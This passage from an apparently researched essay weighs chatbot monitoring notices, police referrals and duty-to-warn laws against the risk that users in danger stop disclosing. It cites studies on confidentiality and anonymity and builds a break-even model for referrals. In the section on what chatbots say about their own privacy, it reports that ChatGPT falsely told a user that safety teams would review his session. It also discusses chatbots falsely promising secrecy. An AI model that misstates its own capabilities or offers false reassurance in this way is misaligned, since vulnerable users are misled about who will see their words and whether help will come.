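Robbins proposes a compromise in which companies keep sensitive conversations only briefly, need permission to train on them, and disclose them in emergencies only through a narrow process that judges oversee. This would address more of users' worries than a privilege would, because it limits the company as well as the courts. Judicial oversight could be slow when someone threatens to act that night, so the law would probably have to let companies act first in the most urgent cases and have a judge review the decision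 afterwards.

### Notices that would make expectations accurate

These reforms would correct users' beliefs only if companies explained the rules where people would see them. Nine of the participants Kwesi and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to recognise conversations about mental health and offer privacy prompts or temporary chats. One suggested a message that began "This is private." Such a notice could easily mislead users, who might read it as either a warning about sensitive information or a promise of secrecy.

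An accurate notice for an adult in the United States, based on OpenAI's published practices, might contain five statements:

- Software checks your messages for signs of danger.
- Our staff may read conversations that it flags.
- We may tell the police if we think you are about to seriously harm someone else.
- Courts can order us to keep or hand over your conversations.
- Medical privacy law usually does not cover what you write here.

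It should also indicate roughly how often these things happen. Someone who learns only that OpenAI may call the police could greatly overestimate the risk, since over three months the company made roughly one referral for every five million weekly users. The third statement is vague about how much evidence OpenAI needs, but making it clearer would require the company to disclose the criteria that Cheon's team could not find.

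Researchers have built notices that appear while people type. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, added a panel to a copy of ChatGPT's interface and tested it with ten computer science students. The panel detects names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details and offers to replace them. It would not flag "I have decided how to do it", which contains no such detail. Removing a name also doesn't hide the writer from a company that knows whose account it is.

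Researchers could test whether a notice works by asking users what would happen, and who would learn of it, if someone described a suicide plan, threatened a neighbour or deleted a chat before a lawsuit began. Comparing the answers with the company's actual practice would show whether users had understood the notice, which asking how comfortable they feel can't do.

### What chatbots say about their own privacy

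The simplest way for a user to find out who can read a conversation is to ask the chatbot, but no published test seems to measure how accurately chatbots answer. ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that OpenAI's safety teams would review his session, although it had no way to request a review. Claude did better on a related question. When prosecutors in Heppner's case asked whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one.

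A chatbot that learned a company's privacy policy during training may give outdated answers if the policy later changed. Companies could reduce this problem by giving the chatbot the current policy whenever a user asks about privacy. The chatbot would still need to say that it can't tell whether a classifier has flagged the conversation or whether a person will read it.

It would be useful for researchers to ask several chatbots the same questions, both in isolation and during a conversation about suicide. A chatbot that accurately describes its company's policy to a calm user might falsely reassure someone who writes, "Promise you won't tell anyone." Researchers should count such reassurances separately from other errors, because they may lead a person to disclose a plan. Robbins wants regulators to penalise companies that misleadingly describe their services as confidential, and the same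 rule could cover what their chatbots promise.

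## Whether people say less when they know they are monitored

If a chatbot accurately tells users that people may read their conversations, users may say less, including some of those in danger whom the company wants to find. This would follow if people are candid partly because they believe nobody is watching, as Weisband and Kiesler suggested. No published experiment seems to have tested this on users of a real chatbot. The closest evidence comes from patients, survey respondents and soldiers, who also had to decide what to tell a listener who might pass it on.

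### Promises of confidentiality

In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, Ford and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 students at three Californian high schools to hear one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor. Depending on the recording, the doctor promised unconditional confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or did not mention it. The students then reported anonymously how they would behave with that doctor.

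Of those who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard neither. Ford's team reports that the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but a simple comparison of the two percentages gives a 95% confidence interval from about -1 to 16 percentage points.

The promise with exceptions most resembles an honest notice on a chatbot. After hearing it, 62% of students said they would return to the doctor, compared with 72% after the unconditional promise and 53% after no promise. Admitting the exceptions therefore put some students off, but it may still have been better than saying nothing, though that nine-point difference could be due to chance. The students were also only predicting what they would do, with nothing at stake in their answers.

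Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995), in *Confidentiality assurances and response*, pooled experiments on survey respondents and found no general benefit from stronger assurances. When the questions were sensitive, assurances improved response, but only slightly. A monitoring notice would therefore probably matter little to someone asking for a recipe and more to someone thinking about suicide. The notice could also have a larger effect than the assurances did, because telling a user who thought she was alone that staff may read her messages is a bigger change than adding a sentence to a survey. In the 2014 experiment with a virtual interviewer, people who believed a hidden person was listening reported more fear.

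Teenagers may worry most about what their parents will find out. In a survey of 1,295 high school students, *Confidentiality in health care* found that 25% would forgo health care in some situations if their parents might learn of it. A teenager who knows that ChatGPT can alert a parent faces a similar choice.

### Soldiers who had to give their names

Lucas and colleagues cite a finding that American soldiers report two to four times as many mental health symptoms when they answer anonymously. It comes from Warner and colleagues (2011), who invited 2,500 soldiers from one brigade to take an anonymous survey in addition to the official questionnaire they were completing. Of those invited, 1,712 took the survey. The difference appeared for depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and suicidal thoughts.

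Soldiers with symptoms may have been more eager to take part, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Even if none of the 788 who did not take part had symptoms, counting them would reduce a twofold difference to about 1.4-fold and a fourfold difference to about 2.7-fold.

Among soldiers who screened positive for depression or PTSD, 20.3% said they were uncomfortable answering honestly on the official form. But if soldiers report symptoms two to four times as often when they are anonymous, half to three-quarters of those with symptoms hide them on that form. Asking users whether a monitoring notice makes them uncomfortable could therefore greatly underestimate how many would stop disclosing.

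Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) used a better design in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* They alternated between two versions of a questionnaire as they handed it out to British military personnel in Iraq. One version was anonymous, and the other asked for a name, service number and address. All but one of the 612 people they approached completed the questionnaire.

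| | Anonymous | With name | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD | 15 of 311 (4.8%) | 5 of 294 (1.7%) | 65% |
| Symptoms of common mental disorders | 69 of 302 (22.9%) | 52 of 288 (18.1%) | 21% |

The reduction for common mental disorders could be due to chance. The reduction for PTSD was statistically significant, but it is based on only 20 cases and could be anywhere from 4% to 87%. The PTSD result is striking because the researchers had promised both groups that commanders would not see their answers and that nobody would be referred for care. A notice that a company may call the police is more threatening than a space for a name. However, Lucas and colleagues found almost no difference between the official and anonymised forms in their small Colorado sample.

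Shame may explain the British result better than concern about confidentiality. Personnel in both groups were about equally likely to think that a visit to mental health services would not stay confidential. But 46.6% of the anonymous group agreed that they would be seen as weak, compared with 34.2% of those who gave their names.

### Duty-to-warn laws and homicide

Duty-to-warn laws modelled on *Tarasoff* could prevent killings, but they could also cause them if violent patients stop talking about their plans or avoid treatment. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, estimated that mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%. This estimate already subtracts any lives the warnings saved.

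An earlier version of the research, Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, describes the method in full. It uses data from 1981 to 2003 to compare each state's homicide rate before and after its law, adjusting for national changes from year to year and for differences in factors such as unemployment and police spending. When Edwards counted each law from the year it passed, the estimated increase was about 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 12%. When he counted from the first full year, it was about 5%, with an interval from 1% to 9%.

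Some of the checks support his interpretation. The estimated increase was larger, between 10% and 13%, for homicides in which the killer was not a stranger, the cases where a therapist could most easily identify the victim. The laws showed no consistent relationship with car theft, larceny or robbery.

In states where courts had only indicated that they would impose a duty, the same method shows homicides by non-strangers about 16% to 18% lower. This is hard to explain if the prospect of a warning silences violent patients, which should increase homicides there too. Edwards also used manslaughter as a check, because therapists' warnings should not affect unplanned killings. But the main manslaughter table in the dissertation repeats nearly every estimate and standard error from the homicide table, apparently by mistake, so it provides no independent evidence.

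The effect is also surprisingly large. Edwards cites research that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share were similar, homicides by this group would have to rise 50% to raise the total by 5%. Edwards responds that the relevant group is larger because it includes people who avoided treatment as a result of the laws. The timing is also a concern, because about half the states had acted by 1986, when crack cocaine was spreading, and Edwards had to measure crack use indirectly through arrests and drug deaths.

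The estimate could be right even if patients disclosed as much as before, because therapists may have refused to treat risky patients. That would reveal little about chatbot users. In surveys that Edwards cites, 25% of therapists in 1978 and 60% in 1993 reported that patients were more reluctant to discuss violent or sensitive thoughts. But he notes that therapists had an incentive to exaggerate the harm done by a law they disliked.

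American chatbot companies can mostly choose whether to refer a user, so they resemble therapists in states that permit warnings without requiring them. Edwards recommends these discretionary laws as an alternative to mandatory ones. His estimate of their effect on homicides was close to zero, but the interval runs from a 10% fall to an 11% rise, so they could be as harmful as mandatory laws appear to be.

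*Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013) reports that duty-to-warn laws were associated with about 9% more suicides among teenagers and no increase among adults. This fits the evidence that adolescents care about confidentiality, but an effect in only one age group could also arise by chance.

### Notices and news about chatbots

Chatbot studies have tested related messages, but not a notice that staff may read a conversation. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, people who discussed loneliness in their first session felt more comfortable with a chatbot that said it would forget them than with one that said it would remember them. The difference disappeared when the first session covered only hobbies and interests. A notice about stored conversations may therefore make new users more uncomfortable than established ones.

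Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' test of a privacy panel comes no closer to showing whether people say less when they know they are monitored. The ten students worked with personal details that the researchers supplied, so they had no secrets of their own to protect. They also always used the chatbot without the panel first, which makes it hard to separate the panel's effect from the effect of practice. *Therapeutic AI and the Hidden Risks of Over-Disclosure* (Anvari and Wehbe, 2025) proposes privacy lessons within mental health chatbots and outlines a study of how they would affect disclosure, but reports no results.

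News about surveillance may make people censor themselves more than privacy notices do. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites research showing that traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects fell immediately after the June 2013 revelations about American internet surveillance, although the surveillance itself had not suddenly increased. The same paper cites evidence that personal legal threats cause more self-censorship than general statements of the law. If chatbot users respond similarly, a report of an arrest could silence more of them than a paragraph in a privacy policy. However, they may respond differently, because someone in distress may need to talk more than a Wikipedia reader needs to read about a subject.

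OpenAI's willingness to report users to the police was in the news by early September 2025, when Techdirt's *OpenAI's Answer to ChatGPT-Related Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) criticised it. The ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected cover the months before and after this news, so researchers could check whether those users revealed less afterwards. Some users may never have seen the news, and changes to ChatGPT around the same time could affect the results.

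A company could get a clearer answer by showing a monitoring notice to randomly chosen users. If 0.15% of users normally disclose suicidal planning or intent in a week, the company would need about a million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-tenth drop in that rate. Most academics couldn't run a study that large, but OpenAI easily could.

### How large a fall would cancel the benefit of referrals

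Suppose 400 people who would otherwise come to harm, or harm someone else, disclose the risk to a chatbot that never refers anyone. The chatbot's reply alone prevents harm in 10% of these cases, or 40. The company then starts referring 5% of the 400, or 20 people, and each referral raises the chance of preventing harm by 50 percentage points. This prevents harm in 10 more cases, 50 in total.

If the company announces the policy and some of the 400 stop disclosing, they lose both the chatbot's reply and the chance of a referral. If 20% stop, 320 people remain, and the policy prevents harm in 12.5% of their cases, or 40, the same number as with no referrals. If more than 20% stop, the announced policy is worse than making no referrals.

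In general, let a be the share of cases in which the reply alone prevents harm, r the share the company refers, and g the amount by which a referral raises the chance of preventing harm. The fall in disclosure that cancels the benefit is:

break-even fall = (r × g) / (a + r × g)

The table keeps g at 50 percentage points.

| Share of people in danger referred | Reply alone works in 5% of cases | In 10% | In 20% |
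|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| 5% | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 20% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 50% | 83% | 71% | 56% |

The more the chatbot's own replies help people, the more people lose by not disclosing. If the replies did no good, an announced referral policy that silenced most people would still be better than no referrals, because the people it silenced would have received no effective help anyway. When a company refers very few people, even a small fall in disclosure could outweigh the benefit of the referrals.

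If disclosure fell by 14%, as willingness to return did between the two promises in Ford's experiment, a company whose replies worked in 10% of cases would have to refer about 3% of the people in danger to make up for the loss. If it fell by 65%, as reports of PTSD did in Fear's study, the company would have to refer about 37%. Neither study measured how a notice on a chatbot affects disclosure, so the true fall could be outside this range.

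### Who falls silent

The formula uses the drop in disclosures among people in danger, but a company usually sees only the drop in total disclosures. Suppose that, besides the 400, 20,000 people disclose similar thoughts but would never come to harm or cause it, and that a notice reduces disclosures by 10%, from 20,400 to 18,360. The result of the 5% referral policy then depends on how many of the people who stopped disclosing were among the 400.

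| Who falls silent | People in danger who still disclose | Their share of all disclosures | Cases in which harm is prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people not in danger | 400 | 2.2% | 50 |
| The same proportion of each group | 360 | 2.0% | 45 |
| 40% of people in danger, 9% of the others | 240 | 1.3% | 30 |

Without referrals or a notice, the chatbot would have prevented harm in 40 cases. In the first row the notice helps, because reviewers have fewer harmless conversations to read. In the last row the notice does more harm than good, although the company sees the same 10% fall as in the first.

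There is some reason to worry about the last possibility. In Fear's study, giving a name seemed to reduce reports of PTSD more than reports of milder disorders, though the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants at higher risk were also less keen on crisis escalation. But some mass shooters may have revealed their intentions as a cry for help, and someone who partly hopes to be stopped may keep talking.

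Whether people hold back also depends on the type of danger. Someone planning an attack has reason to hide it from a company that calls the police. A suicidal adult using ChatGPT has less reason, because OpenAI directs such users to crisis services. But a vague notice that "we may contact the authorities" could frighten both. Someone like Ellen might stop typing because she fears a police visit, even though OpenAI's policy doesn't provide for one. A notice that explains self-harm and threats to others separately could therefore preserve more candour than a shorter one.

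### Whether people would heed a notice

Many people may ignore a notice that they are being monitored. Most of the users whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed never read privacy policies, and the researchers conclude that disclaimers do little to curb sensitive disclosure. If so, a notice would barely reduce the information available for triage. But a notice that nobody reads doesn't inform anyone, so a company can't cite unchanged behaviour as proof that its users accept being monitored.

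Others may understand the notice but keep talking because they want help. Some of the people Kwesi's team interviewed knew the risks but kept talking for this reason. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* cites evidence that human-like cues and empathetic replies can increase disclosure even among people who care about privacy. But interviews with current users miss people who stopped using chatbots because of privacy, so they probably understate how much notices deter people.

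A more hopeful possibility is that people trust a service more when it explains its limits. Ford's results are consistent with this, since the promise with exceptions did at least as well as no promise. This effect may be especially plausible for chatbots because many users already suspect that their conversations are not private, and some may imagine something worse than the truth.

The response to a disclosure may affect trust as much as the notice does. *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*, in Psychiatric News, describes an earlier study by Warner in which soldiers were more likely to engage in care when a professional saw them immediately after screening than when they were referred elsewhere. A notice that offers a conversation with a trained person may deter fewer people than one that mentions only police.

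### Concealing the review

In the example, a company that kept its referrals secret would at first prevent harm in 50 cases, compared with 45 if a notice stopped a tenth of people in danger from speaking up. Anyone who thinks saving lives outweighs users' right to know could cite this difference to argue for telling users as little as possible.

But referrals are hard to keep secret when they lead to arrests. Suppose each total covers one year, and the secret comes out after two years, causing disclosure to fall by 30%. The company would have prevented harm in ten extra cases over those two years, but it would then prevent harm in only 35 cases a year instead of 45, which would erase the gain after one more year.

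Secrecy also keeps users from deciding whether to take a risk that falls mainly on them. Someone who types a violent thought without meaning to act on it may face an investigation, and might have told a friend instead if they had known about the monitoring. Cheon and colleagues argue that companies may scan and review conversations to prevent abuse if they disclose the scope and standards of that review. In their view, the company must justify a referral, and using the same conversation to punish someone needs a separate justification. A company could meet much of this standard without publishing every phrase its classifier looks for, since a full list would help people evade it.

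What users are told about their data can differ from what happens to it. In the experiment on remembering and forgetting, the researchers told some participants that the chatbot would not retain their conversations, but logged every message to fix technical problems and count words. They did not inspect the content, and an ethics board had approved the study. Participants might still have objected, and users of a commercial chatbot have no ethics board to protect them.

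The law could encourage companies to be open, but Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, warns that a broad duty to protect people might instead lead them to stop monitoring so that they could claim not to have known of any danger. Lior expects courts to reject that defence, but still favours a narrow duty. She also argues that such a duty would fit AI companies more easily than therapists because digital services have weaker norms of confidentiality. That argument is less convincing if users confide because they expect more confidentiality than the companies provide.

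A monitoring notice can also mislead users about whether they will get help. Lior describes a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, which alleges that his Google account was flagged 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but that Google never restricted or suspended it. A suicidal user who reads that "our staff may review your messages" might assume that someone will notice and help. An honest notice would therefore have to say that a person may read the conversation but that there may be no response.
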